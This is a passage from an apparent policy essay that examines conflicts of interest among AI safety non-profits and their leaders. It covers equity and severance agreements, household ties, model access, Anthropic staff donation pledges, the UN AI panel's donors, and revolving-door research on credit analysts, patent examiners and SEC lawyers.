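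If McCandlish's account is right, Anthropic put much less pressure on departing employees than OpenAI did. Anyone who refused to sign would have lost a severance payment but kept the equity they had already earned. But the secrecy was just as misleading, and more embarrassing for a company whose founders had left OpenAI partly over safety.

Anthropic's promise was also narrower than a full release. A former employee who thought the company was lobbying dishonestly or mistreating its staff might wonder whether that counted as a safety concern. Anthropic could remove the doubt by releasing everyone from the old agreements completely, as OpenAI did for most of its former employees.

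### Family and household links

A leader who leaves a company may still live with someone who works there, which can give the leader a financial interest in the company, access to private information and a reason for loyalty. In California, where many AI companies are based, whatever either spouse earns during a marriage generally belongs to both of them. A leader who has sold all their own shares may therefore still own half of their spouse's.

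Holden Karnofsky's marriage to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is the clearest example. They married in 2017, before Anthropic existed. Under California's community property rule, he would normally have had an interest in any shares she earned there, unless they had agreed otherwise. METR disclosed his financial interest through her, which showed his position better than a statement of his own holdings would have.

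Christiano also has a tie to METR through his wife, Ajeya Cotra, who is on its technical staff. He sits on the committee that can delay OpenAI's releases, so he might have to weigh a METR report that she worked on. He might trust it too readily, or METR's staff might hesitate to embarrass a colleague's husband. There is no sign that either has happened, and Christiano and Cotra were each well known as safety researchers before he joined the OpenAI Foundation.

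A non-profit may benefit from a household link, because a leader with a spouse at an AI company probably understands its culture better than most outsiders. But neither can properly share confidential information at home, and nobody else would know if they did. Couples are bound to form in such a small field, so an organisation that refused to hire anyone with a partner at an AI company would lose good people. Nor could it reasonably ask a leader to end a marriage, as it might ask them to sell shares.

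### Access to models and computing credits

AI companies can also support a former employee's research without paying them. They may offer a non-profit computing credits, which cover use of their models up to a set amount, or access to unreleased models. Some evaluators get deeper access, such as a version of a model without its usual safeguards. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it has accepted free access and credits.

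Credits are easier to replace than access to unreleased models. If a study needs $200,000 worth of model use and the company withdraws its credits, the non-profit can ask a donor for the money, but no donor can buy access that the developer refuses to give. An evaluator whose reputation depends on testing models before release therefore has more to fear from losing access than from losing credits.

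The company may also ask to read a report before the evaluator publishes it. This is reasonable if the company only wants to remove trade secrets or instructions for misusing the model, but it becomes a problem if the company can delay the report until after the launch or decide for itself that an embarrassing result is confidential. A non-profit can protect itself by agreeing in advance on a short deadline for comments and on what the company may remove.

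The public benefits from this access too, because an evaluator that has to wait for release can find a dangerous flaw only after customers are using the model. But a company may offer access to a former insider, as OpenAI did to Miles Brundage, mainly because old colleagues like and trust them. If so, the non-profit could lose its access when those colleagues leave the company, or when the non-profit's leader criticises them. Access would be more dependable under a written agreement that guaranteed it for a fixed period, whatever the evaluator published.

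## When a tie is a conflict of interest

A tie becomes a conflict of interest when the person who has it owes somebody a judgement that the tie might sway. Someone who leaves OpenAI with $1 million of shares and opens a bakery has no conflict, because nobody relies on a baker's opinion of OpenAI's models. If the same person took a job auditing OpenAI instead, they would have a conflict from the first day.

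### The definition

The most widely used definition of a conflict of interest comes from medicine, where drug companies pay many of the doctors who test and prescribe their products. The political philosopher Dennis Thompson distinguished the primary interest a professional is supposed to serve from secondary interests such as money (*Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest*, 1993). Under this definition, a conflict exists when judgement about the primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest" (quoted in Spevick, *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*, 2003).

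In 2009, an Institute of Medicine committee defined a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that "creates a risk" of undue influence, according to the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*. Under this definition, a conflict exists whether or not the person is actually influenced, so pointing one out is not an accusation of dishonesty.

An outside evaluator's primary interest is to report accurately how dangerous a model is. Secondary interests include shares, fees, promotion, recognition and favours to friends. Most of these are respectable, and they do harm only when they outweigh the primary interest. Money does not necessarily corrupt people more than friendship or ambition, but conflict rules concentrate on it because it is easier to count.

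People with a conflict often say they would never let money affect their work. They may be right, but outsiders cannot see their motives, and investigating them properly would be slow and intrusive. Others ask critics to judge their report and ignore the shares they own. This argument is stronger in AI than in medicine, because a second evaluator can sometimes repeat an AI test in an afternoon. It fails when only one evaluator had access to an unreleased model.

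The philosopher Michael Davis, in *Commentary on "Boundary Between Professional Engineering Society and State Licensing Board"*, holds that a person has a conflict of interest when they are supposed to exercise judgement on someone else's behalf and have a special connection or commitment that makes them less likely to judge correctly. Philosophers still argue about the details, and Schwab (2019), in *Defining Conflicts of Interest in Terms of Judgment*, thought a clear definition "remains elusive". These disagreements rarely matter for an auditor who owns shares in the company being audited, but they matter more for critics who speak only for themselves.

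Conflicts also vary in severity. The National Academies assess how likely undue influence is from the size of the secondary interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and how much discretion the person has. They also consider how much harm a bad decision could do and whether anyone independent would review it. An engineer who runs a fixed set of questions through a model has little room to favour its developer, but the leader who writes the report's conclusion has much more. A member of the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee has wide discretion over decisions that could affect millions of people, so even a modest secondary interest would be serious.

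### Potential and apparent conflicts

Professional codes often distinguish actual conflicts from potential and apparent ones, as UBC's *Ethics and Conflict of Interest* does. A leader who owns shares in a company that their non-profit is auditing has an actual conflict. The conflict is potential if the non-profit has no plans to audit the company but might do so next year. A conflict is apparent if a reasonable observer would think the leader's judgement was likely to be compromised.

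Under Davis's test, an apparent conflict is *merely* apparent if the person can show, when asked, that they do not have the interest. Paul Christiano did this for one of his ties by saying that he owned no OpenAI equity. Wojciech Zaremba could also say whether he has shares, but until he does, people can reasonably suspect a conflict.

The National Academies object to a separate category for apparent conflicts. They argue that every conflict is partly a matter of appearances, since outsiders never see the motives. Calling some conflicts "actual" suggests that the others don't count until somebody misbehaves, and a loose rule about appearances lets an uninformed critic cast suspicion on proper conduct. The Government of Canada's *Apparent Conflict of Interest* gives appearances more weight, on the grounds that they can damage democracy as easily as real impropriety. But it is about public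 officials, whom Canadian courts hold to a stricter standard than other people.

Safety non-profits fall somewhere between the two. They are private bodies, but governments and the public rely on some of them for tests that no regulator carries out. Davis's version seems the most workable for them because it lets outsiders ask a reasonable question and gives the leader a way to answer it.

A person can also be short of time without having divided loyalties. The National Academies call this a conflict of commitment. Christiano's non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation and his government post would compete for his time even if their goals were identical. He could ease that conflict by giving up a post, but not by selling shares.

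### The duty of loyalty

Directors of an American charity owe it a duty of loyalty. When they make decisions for the charity, they must put its interests ahead of their own and those of any other organisation they belong to. The duty does not forbid outside interests. In California, for example, a charity can do business with one of its own directors if the deal is fair to the charity and it could not reasonably have found a better one. A majority of the directors must also approve the deal, knowing about the interest and without counting the interested director's vote.

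British law covers potential conflicts more explicitly. The Companies Act 2006 requires directors to avoid situations in which their interests conflict, or "possibly may conflict", with the company's, although the other directors can often authorise an exception. The act applies to non-profit companies such as ControlAI as well as to businesses.

A charity director owes loyalty to the charity and its purpose, which may not match what its managers want or what would increase the value of its investments. Where a director's loyalty lay was a central question in the best-known boardroom dispute at OpenAI about an outside role. An earlier departure from the same board looked much simpler.

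### Elon Musk leaves OpenAI's board

Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in February 2018, when it was still entirely a non-profit. Tesla, the car company he runs, was developing AI for self-driving cars. OpenAI said his departure would "eliminate a potential future conflict" (Huddleston, 2018, *Elon Musk Is Leaving the Board of an AI Safety Group*). Musk was to remain an adviser and donor.

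Musk had an actual conflict of interest at least eight months before he left OpenAI's board, so "potential" and "future" were both too mild. In June 2017 Tesla had hired Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, to run its computer vision work. As a director of OpenAI, Musk had a duty to help it keep its best people, while as Tesla's chief executive he had a reason to recruit them. Resigning took away his vote, which was the right remedy for a director, but it did less to limit the information and influence he might have as an adviser.

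In March 2024, days after Musk sued it, OpenAI gave a different account of his departure. It published emails and a statement saying that he had wanted majority ownership and control of a planned for-profit arm, and had later suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla. By then OpenAI had an obvious interest in making Musk look bad, though he had written some of the emails himself. If its account is right, the conflict of interest was real, but citing it was also a polite way to describe a struggle for control that Musk had lost. A declared conflict may therefore not be the whole reason for a resignation.

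### Helen Toner's paper

In October 2023, Toner was a director of OpenAI and worked at CSET, the Georgetown research centre. That month, she and two colleagues published a CSET paper on how governments and companies can make their promises about AI believable, for example by giving something up. They compared OpenAI's release of ChatGPT unfavourably with Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot, Claude.

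The New York Times reported the next month that Sam Altman had told Toner the paper could harm OpenAI, which the Federal Trade Commission was investigating at the time. She defended it as academic research.

Altman's complaint has some merit. Readers give a director's criticism extra weight because they assume she has seen confidential information, and Toner could have raised her concerns with the board first. But Toner was a director of a charity, so she owed her loyalty to its mission of making sure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone, not to ChatGPT's reputation. If OpenAI's releases were pushing competitors to cut corners, saying so arguably served that mission, even if it embarrassed the company.

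Toner had no obvious secondary interest that would make this a conflict of interest in Thompson's sense. There is no sign that she owned Anthropic shares. She had previously worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of CSET, and one of Open Philanthropy's leaders was married to Anthropic's president. That connection was worth knowing about but fairly remote. Her position looks more like what the National Academies call a conflict of obligation, meaning a conflict between two legitimate duties. Hers were to publish what she thought as a researcher and to be discreet, as a director, about the organisation she oversaw.

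Altman's conflict was much clearer, because the board could dismiss him and he therefore had a personal interest in who sat on it. Toner said in 2024 that after the paper came out, he had lied to other directors to try to remove her. She is not a neutral witness, since she had voted to dismiss him in November 2023. Still, a chief executive should not lead an effort to remove a director who supervises him, whatever he thinks of her research.

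### Advisers, friends and people with grudges

An adviser who earns almost nothing, as Dan Hendrycks did at xAI, can still have a conflict, because the role brings access and standing. The National Academies regard a continuing advisory role as riskier than a single speaking fee, because it ties the adviser more closely to the company. The conflict matters when the adviser's non-profit must decide whether to criticise that company or one of its competitors, and matters less when the adviser is helping a government with something that affects every developer equally.

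Suppose a former OpenAI employee has sold all their shares but still goes climbing every week with the people who train its models. The National Academies' list of secondary interests includes favours to friends, and Davis's "special connection" would certainly include friendship. But a rule against having friends at AI companies would disqualify many of the people able to evaluate a model. A better rule would stop the evaluator from deciding whether a close friend's work was negligent, but let them test a model built by strangers at the same company.

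An embittered former employee might exaggerate a company's failings for the satisfaction of being proved right. If they are writing a personal essay, they have a bias but not a conflict of interest as Davis defines it, because nobody has appointed them to judge. If a safety non-profit hires them to audit the company, they do have a conflict, because their grudge could distort the audit just as owning shares in the company could, though in the opposite direction.

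Someone who left a company because they concluded that its models were dangerous has a strong opinion about the primary interest itself, which is different from a grudge. Treating that opinion as a conflict of interest would disqualify everyone who had thought about the question and reached an answer. The person should still be able to say what evidence would change their mind.

Shares in a competitor are hard to assess as a conflict of interest because they may give an evaluator a reason to be harsh about one company and gentle about the industry. Suppose the head of an evaluator owns $400,000 of shares in one AI company and is testing another company's model. If the head reports that the developer was unusually careless, customers might switch to the competitor and raise its shares by 2%, a gain of $8,000. If the head reports that the whole industry has the same flaw, new regulation might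 follow and lower those shares by 5%, a loss of $20,000. With these invented percentages, the head is $28,000 better off blaming the developer alone than blaming the whole industry.

Musk had a competitor's interest when he signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause. He incorporated xAI that same month, and a pause would have given the new company time to catch up. The timing explains why some people discounted his signature. But he had been warning about AI for years before he started xAI, so the timing does not show that he was insincere.

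### When the whole organisation has the interest

An organisation can have a conflict of interest even if none of its staff does. The OpenAI Foundation has one through its stake in OpenAI. A non-profit that hopes for a large donation also has an interest of its own, which staff declarations of shareholdings would not reveal.

Moving shares from a person to a charity can turn one kind of conflict into the other. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, and Cari Tuna are the couple behind Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that their spokesperson told The New York Times they had transferred their Anthropic stake to an unnamed non-profit in 2025 so that they would not profit personally. The transfer addresses the suspicion that the couple fund AI safety to enrich themselves. But the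 non-profit will have more to give away if Anthropic does well, so whoever runs it still has a reason to care about the share price.

### The money Anthropic's staff have promised

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 created a similar but much larger interest. The company, its employees and its founders have all promised to give away shares (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*).

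| Source of the gifts | Approximate value | When the money could move |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, with 5% of the company's shares | $74 billion on 23 November 2026 | No timetable yet |
| Shares pledged by employees | $23 billion at $95 a share | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's matching gifts | $53 billion at $95 a share | Depends on the employees' pledges |
| The seven founders' promise of 80% of their equity | $112 billion at the $83 offer price | Some around May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |

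These figures change with the share price. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated the founders' promise alone at about $38 billion, based on Anthropic's February 2026 valuation. By October it was worth nearly $80 billion, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). The promise is also the least certain of the four, because Anthropic's filing for the listing describes the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

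About half of Anthropic's staff take part in the donation programme. The company matches shares pledged by longer-serving employees three to one, and those pledged by newer staff one to one. Anthropic owns the Public Benefit Fund outright, so a charity that takes money from the fund is taking money from the company. A gift from an employee creates a less direct tie to the company, even if Anthropic has matched it.

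Most of this money will probably go to causes other than AI safety, such as global health and animal welfare. Even a small share would transform the field, though. Suppose that 1% of the employees' pledges and the matching gifts went to safety non-profits. That would be

($23 billion + $53 billion) × 1% = $760 million.

Employing all of the roughly 1,100 people in the 2025 count would cost $220 million a year, assuming $200,000 per person. The 1% would pay for the entire field, including the safety teams inside companies, for almost three and a half years.

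### Whether expected gifts soften criticism

Many of the non-profits that might receive this money are supposed to hold Anthropic to account. In February 2026 the company updated its Responsible Scaling Policy to recommend that AI developers have independent bodies review their safety claims. These reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. But Holden Karnofsky, who led the update, pointed out that many employees have friends in AI safety and could become major donors to the non-profits best placed to review it, Transformer reported.

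A reviewer that has received nothing from Anthropic's staff but expects $20 million next year technically complies with that rule, but may still hesitate to publish a damning report this winter. An expected gift is harder to police than a received one because it doesn't appear in any accounts, and the reviewer may not have admitted even to itself that it is counting on the money. This makes the months before employees can give away most of their shares an awkward time to review Anthropic.

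Like the OpenAI Foundation, donors can shape the field by choosing what to fund. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum predicted that people from the AI industry would be reluctant "to bite the hand that feeds them" and would favour charities that suited their interests. Non-profits that test models or study alignment could grow quickly, while those that want to stop Anthropic's work might get little funding. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group to serve Anthropic's interests. A refusal alone doesn't prove this, because a funder can have other reasons to turn down a campaign group. It would be stronger evidence if non-profits lost grants soon after criticising Anthropic.

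There is also a decent case for employee donations. Thousands of employees deciding separately where to give have much less power over a charity than a single large donor. Coefficient Giving itself complained in October 2025 that it provided too much of the field's money, and urged others to "correct our blind spots". Many of Anthropic's staff joined because they were worried about AI, and some may want to fund criticism that their employer would not welcome. The philosopher Leif Wenar thinks that paying people to hold you accountable is always risky, but he told Transformer that he would be very enthusiastic about employees using their wealth to improve their own industry.

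Both sides are probably right about different donors. A $50,000 gift from an engineer who has no say in how Anthropic treats the recipient creates little pressure, but a promise of $50 million from a founder who decides which evaluators see the next model creates a great deal. METR's policy makes roughly this distinction. It refuses money from AI companies, their executives and the people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and METR says it has been stricter in practice. Epoch AI accepts money from AI companies. In March 2026 the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had no published policies on gifts from these companies' employees.

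Transformer has an interest here too. Coefficient Giving is its main funder, as it disclosed in the article.

### The *AI Frontiers* essay

Williams (2026) extended the criticism to the effective altruism movement in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, published on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and they have supplied much of AI safety's funding and many of its staff. Williams argued that the movement had grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and that "humanists" should take the lead instead.

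The complaint about closeness concerns conflicts of interest, and the ties are real. Karnofsky co-founded two of effective altruism's main institutions and is married to Anthropic's president. Moskovitz funded AI safety research and invested in Anthropic. The complaint about handing the future to AI is a disagreement about values. If some effective altruists would welcome a world run by machines, they would hold that view even if they owned no shares.

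Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, similarly blurs the two. He objects that effective altruists think they know better than everyone else where their riches should go. That belief may be arrogant, but choosing where to give your own money is not a conflict of interest.

*AI Frontiers* is also connected to the dispute. Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety, which published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, launched *AI Frontiers* in 2025. Hendrycks has a link to xAI, and the centre has a past tie to the movement Williams criticised, having accepted several million dollars from Open Philanthropy in its early years. These connections don't make Williams wrong, but they suggest that almost everyone who knows this field well enough to criticise its ties has some too.

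The strongest answer to Williams is that a movement doesn't make decisions the way a company does. Some effective altruists work at Anthropic, others campaign for a ban on superintelligence, and many spend their careers on malaria and have no reason to care about either. Conflicts of interest belong to the particular people and organisations that have a judgement to make. It is fair to ask whether Coefficient Giving can be impartial about Anthropic, but the answer has little bearing on a charity that distributes bed nets.

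### The UN panel's donors

Governments have faced the same problem. The United Nations' panel of 40 experts, set up to assess AI for member states, first met in March 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* argued that the panel would have to balance scientific independence against political legitimacy.

On 25 September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The UN responded by acknowledging "conflicts" of interest. Under the National Academies' definition, the UN was admitting that the panel's judgement was at risk, not that anyone had distorted the findings.

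The risk depended on how directly the panellist benefited from the money. A panellist whose salary comes from a major Anthropic shareholder has a strong reason to be careful, while one whose university once accepted a grant from the same person for a different department has hardly any. A useful declaration would give the amount, the date and the recipient, so that governments could tell these cases apart.

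The panel's preliminary report, published in July, shows how difficult it is to detect bias from a report's text alone. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, criticised its definition of AI for leaving out the people who design and train the systems. That omission could suit AI companies, but Salvaggio traced the same drift through major policy definitions since 2019, including those of the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. He attributed the panel's wording to an apparent attempt at neutrality. The panel may have inherited its definition, which would explain the omission without any influence from donors.

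### Corporate gifts and American regulation

Nobody can tell from a single report whether it reflects a donor's influence or honest agreement. Economists have tried to separate the two using thousands of documents. In *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), Marianne Bertrand and four colleagues studied the written comments that companies and non-profits sent to US federal agencies about proposed rules from 2003 to 2016. They matched these comments to records of grants from large companies' charitable foundations.

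They found that a non-profit became more likely to comment on the same rules as a company shortly after the company gave it money. Its comments also resembled the company's more closely than other non-profits' comments did. When a company's recent grantees had commented on a rule, the agency's discussion of the final version was closer to what the company had written.

The timing is the most persuasive evidence. If companies and non-profits merely shared long-standing interests, they should have commented on the same rules before the grant as well as after it. The study still cannot prove that the money changed anyone's mind. A company may choose a non-profit that already agrees with it, then pay for the staff time needed to write a comment. Regulators would still be misled, because they would not know that one of two seemingly independent commenters had funded the other.

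In an earlier paper, published in 2020, Bertrand and three of the same colleagues estimated that 6.3% of giving by large American companies' foundations might be politically motivated. That was about two and a half times what the companies gave through their political action committees, which fund election campaigns. The rest of the foundations' giving, more than nine-tenths of the total, had no detectable political purpose.

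These results apply most directly to Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, because a company controls it, just as companies control their foundations. They apply less directly to gifts from individual employees, who may disagree with their employer and with one another. Once the grants and gifts begin, researchers could repeat the study on AI by comparing safety non-profits' later comments on proposed AI rules with those they filed before spring 2027. This would work only if the non-profits published who had funded them and when.

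## Whether past or future employment biases judgement

Bertrand and her colleagues could look for donors' influence because they had thousands of documents and knew when companies made each grant. Other economists have used a similar approach to study the influence of future jobs. They compare the decisions of officials and analysts who later moved to industry with those of colleagues who stayed, and check whether the movers had treated the firms that hired them more favourably. Nobody seems to have done this for AI safety non-profits, so the closest evidence comes from credit ratings, patents, law enforcement and lobbying.

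### Independence in fact and in appearance

Financial auditors distinguish between independence in fact and independence in appearance. People are independent in fact if outside pressure and personal interests do not affect their judgement. They are independent in appearance if a reasonable outsider who knew about their ties would have no good reason to doubt their independence.

An evaluator who owns shares in the company whose model they are testing does not appear independent, even if their report is fair. But a secret tie can make someone appear more independent than they are. Until OpenAI's exit agreements became public, for example, Jacob Hilton looked freer to criticise the company than he was.

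*Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2015) quotes Mary Schapiro at the 2009 hearing on her appointment to run the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces American investment law. She worried about employees joining a firm and "leaving everybody to wonder whether they showed some favor" to it while still at the SEC.

A non-profit can protect its appearance of independence with rules, such as a ban on owning shares in the companies it tests. To find out whether people are actually independent, researchers have to examine their decisions.

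### Two hypotheses

deHaan and colleagues call the pessimistic view the rent-seeking hypothesis. If firms recruit officials for their influence over former colleagues, an official who wants such a job has a reason to build friendly relations with likely employers and go easy on them. Under the human capital hypothesis, firms recruit officials for their expertise. An official who wants to leave should then master the subject and be visibly good at the job, which for a prosecutor means bringing tough cases.

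An evaluator who hopes to work for an AI company might describe a dangerous flaw in mild terms. They might also work harder to find flaws that the company's own testers had missed, because finding one could impress the company.

A past job at a company could also make someone more or less critical of it. Former employees may feel loyal to old friends or still see problems the way the company does. But they may also know where the company is weakest, as Miles Brundage did when he disputed OpenAI's account of its GPT-2 release.

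### Credit analysts

Rating agencies such as Moody's grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, and their analysts often leave to work for companies they have rated. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared the ratings these analysts gave their future employers with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. An improvement in a company's finances should make every agency more favourable, so if only the departing analyst's agency becomes more favourable, the finances are probably not the reason.

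The analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before they changed jobs. There was no sign that they inflated other companies' ratings, so they had not simply become more generous. The inflated ratings also became a worse guide to the companies' credit quality, judged against financial market measures. The effect was modest, at roughly a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely ratings vary), according to *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018).

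This comparison can't show the analysts' motives. An analyst might deliberately inflate a company's rating in the hope of being hired, but one who sincerely overrates the company might also rate it generously and want to work there. The rating would be wrong in either case.

Stock analysts show a similar pattern. *It's Showtime*, a paper about their careers, describes a 2014 study by Lourie which found that analysts who joined a company they had covered were more likely to have set higher price targets for its shares.

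Kempf (2019), in *The Job Rating Game*, found more reassuring evidence at Moody's. She followed 245 analysts who issued 24,406 ratings of loan-backed securities between 2000 and 2009. Investment banks put these securities together and sell them to investors. Of these analysts, 27% later joined a prestigious bank that arranged deals rated by Moody's, and 13% joined one whose deals they had rated themselves. A separate team at Moody's corrected ratings that turned out to be wrong, so Kempf measured each analyst's accuracy by how much correction their ratings needed.

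The banks preferred accurate analysts. An analyst one standard deviation more accurate than others rating similar products at the same time was 5.5 percentage points (78%) more likely to get a job at one of the banks.

The prospect of a bank job also seemed to improve analysts' work. Kempf tested this using sudden changes in banks' demand for staff and the departures of analysts who had started in the same year but rated different products. When an analyst's chance of a bank job rose by one standard deviation, their accuracy improved by 38–44%.

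But Kempf also found signs that some analysts favoured prospective employers. Analysts who were optimistic about one bank's deals were more likely to get a job at that bank, although optimistic ratings in general did not help them get hired. According to ProMarket, an economics publication at the University of Chicago, analysts in their last year at Moody's performed worse than usual when rating their future employers' securities. Kempf considers such cases rare.

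The main weakness of Kempf's comparison is that it covers only one agency, Moody's. If everyone there was too generous to the banks, even the most accurate analyst could have been too generous. This is a serious possibility, because Moody's gave its top grade to many mortgage securities that collapsed in the financial crisis.

### Patent examiners

The strongest evidence of favouritism comes from the US patent office. Examiners there decide whether to grant patents, and many later join the law firms that file applications for inventors. Tabakovic and Wollmann studied just over a million applications from late 2001 to the end of 2015 and matched the examiners to the firms that later hired them.

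The patent office assigns applications roughly at random among examiners who specialise in the same technology, so examiners can't favour a firm by choosing its easiest applications. Tabakovic and Wollmann could also compare one examiner's decisions across firms and different examiners' decisions on the same firm. Examiners granted 12.6–17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them, or about 8 to 12 extra patents for every 100 applications.

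Examiners also favoured firms that might have hired them. They were 6.2–11% more likely to grant patents to other firms in the same ZIP code as the one they eventually joined. Firms near an examiner's old university were also more likely to get patents, but only if the examiner later left for a law firm.

Patent examiners favoured their future employers most in years when firms were hiring many examiners, and less during recessions. This makes it less likely that they simply admired those firms' work, because admiration should not depend on the job market. The extra patents also seem to have been worse, since patents granted to future employers received 21–27% fewer citations from later patents.

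Tabakovic and Wollmann did not find explicit deals between examiners and firms. They point out that an unspoken understanding, or a habit of being polite to possible employers, would produce the same pattern as such deals. They also can't tell from their data whether the hope of a law firm job made examiners work harder in general. If it did, the public might be better off with examiners who were free to leave, despite some favouritism.

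### Securities lawyers

deHaan and colleagues tested the two hypotheses on 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007. By the end of the study, 31% of the lawyers had left for private law firms and 58% were still at the SEC. A case counted as more aggressive if the SEC collected larger damages, referred it for criminal prosecution or charged the company's chief executive personally.

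In cases that involved damages, SEC lawyers who later joined law firms had won larger amounts than their colleagues. There was no difference in the likelihood of a criminal case or of charges against the chief executive. But lawyers who joined firms that specialised in defending clients against the SEC had been tougher on all three measures, so these firms seem to have wanted the SEC's toughest lawyers. Moving from a typical firm to one at the 75th percentile of specialisation was associated with 28% higher damages, a 6.8% higher likelihood of a criminal case and a 7.4% higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive.

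There were some exceptions among lawyers who went to these specialist firms. Those based in Washington, close to the SEC's senior officials, had been weaker on some measures, as had those who joined firms with many former SEC employees. Contacts are probably most useful in these situations, so the rent-seeking hypothesis may be right about a minority of cases.

The study's biggest gap is that it examines cases only after the SEC has filed charges. A lawyer who wanted to favour a firm could try to have an investigation dropped, and the SEC does not publish data on investigations that end without charges. Michael Smallberg of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told The New York Times that his organisation had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before cases reached litigation.

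deHaan and colleagues partly answered this by looking at cases that had attracted heavy media coverage, which the SEC could not easily have dropped. Lawyers who wanted to be lenient would have had to show it in the charges or penalties, but there was no sign that they did. This makes hidden favours somewhat less likely without ruling them out. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, still considered the research on SEC staff moves inconclusive.

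*Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, a newer study, looks at when companies hire former regulators. After an agency's rules became one standard deviation more restrictive for them, companies appointed 10.3–28.9% more of its former staff than average. A company facing stricter rules might want help to follow or weaken them, so the timing doesn't favour either hypothesis. It does suggest that AI companies will recruit more people from government testing bodies as regulation grows.

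### Former employers and old contacts

There is much less evidence about bias towards a former employer, which is the main worry when a leader leaves an AI company to run a safety non-profit. deHaan and colleagues checked whether SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms were more lenient than other SEC lawyers, and found no systematic difference. But they had only 195 pairings of a lawyer with a case, so they could easily have missed a small bias. The test also covered enforcement in general, not how the lawyers treated their former firms.

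People can also absorb an industry's attitudes without being offered a job. An article in ProMarket points out that SEC lawyers deal constantly with the lawyers who defend companies, but rarely with those who sue companies on behalf of investors. The SEC lawyers may come to share the defence lawyers' low opinion of investor lawsuits. A former AI company executive whose friends nearly all work in the industry could be influenced in the same way, and selling their shares would not prevent it.

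Old contacts can also be worth a lot of money. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2010) used data from 1998 to 2008 to measure how the revenue of lobbyists who had been congressional aides changed when the politician they had worked for left Congress. It compared them with lobbyists whose former bosses belonged to the same party and chamber but stayed.

When a senator left office, the revenue of a lobbyist who had been the senator's aide fell by 24%, or about $182,000 a year for a typical lobbyist. The lobbyist knew as much about lawmaking as before, so clients must have been paying partly for the connection to the senator. Revenue was still about 20% lower three years later. The loss was largest, at 36%, when the senator had sat on the Finance Committee, which deals with taxes. When a member of the House of Representatives left, the average effect was small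 and could have been due to chance.

This study measures what clients paid lobbyists, so it has no direct evidence that senators did favours for their former aides' clients. Also, only 88 of the lobbyists lost a connection to a senator. The study is therefore good evidence that access is valuable, but weak evidence that it distorts decisions.

Former AI company leaders probably benefit from friendships with old colleagues, who can give the leaders' non-profits early access to models. They therefore have a reason to protect those friendships even if they own no shares in the company and don't want to return.

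### Why the findings disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the jobs.

| People studied | Was the future employer affected by the decision? | Would a mistake be noticed? | Freedom to decide | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit analysts (Cornaggia and colleagues) | Yes, it was the company rated | Possibly, since other agencies rated it too | Considerable | Lenient towards the future employer |
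| Moody's analysts (Kempf) | Sometimes, when it had arranged the deal | Often, by a separate team | Considerable | More accurate overall, but generous to particular banks |
| Patent examiners (Tabakovic and Wollmann) | Yes, it had filed the application | Seldom | Very great | Lenient towards the future employer |
| SEC lawyers (deHaan and colleagues) | Not usually | Often, by opposing lawyers | Open to dispute | Tougher, with some exceptions |

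The most important difference is whether the future employer gained from the decision. Patent examiners and SEC lawyers both left for law firms, but an examiner who granted a patent directly helped the firm that had applied for it. An SEC lawyer who was hard on another firm's client did their future employer no harm, and may even have helped it, because companies facing a tougher SEC need better lawyers.

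Both hypotheses can therefore be true of the same person. Kempf's analysts had good reason to be accurate about most deals but generous about those from the bank they wanted to join. A study that averages over all of someone's decisions will mostly detect their skill. Favours are more likely to show up when a study singles out decisions about a future employer.

It also matters whether anyone would notice a bad decision. At Moody's, a separate team could correct a rating. At the patent office, a supervisor had to approve each examiner's decision, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe this approval as mostly a "rubber stamp". The supervisors were busy with their own cases and had a reason to keep their units' output high.

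Favouritism is also easier when the rules leave more room for judgement. An examiner can usually justify either asking for narrower wording in an application or accepting it as written. If a checklist gave every examiner the same answer, an examiner would have to break the rules openly to help a friend.

### Industry influence on AI policy

Policymakers often know less about AI than the companies they want to regulate, so they ask those companies for advice. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that the companies have interests of their own. Relying on their advice can lead to regulatory capture, in which an industry's influence makes policy serve the industry at the public's expense.

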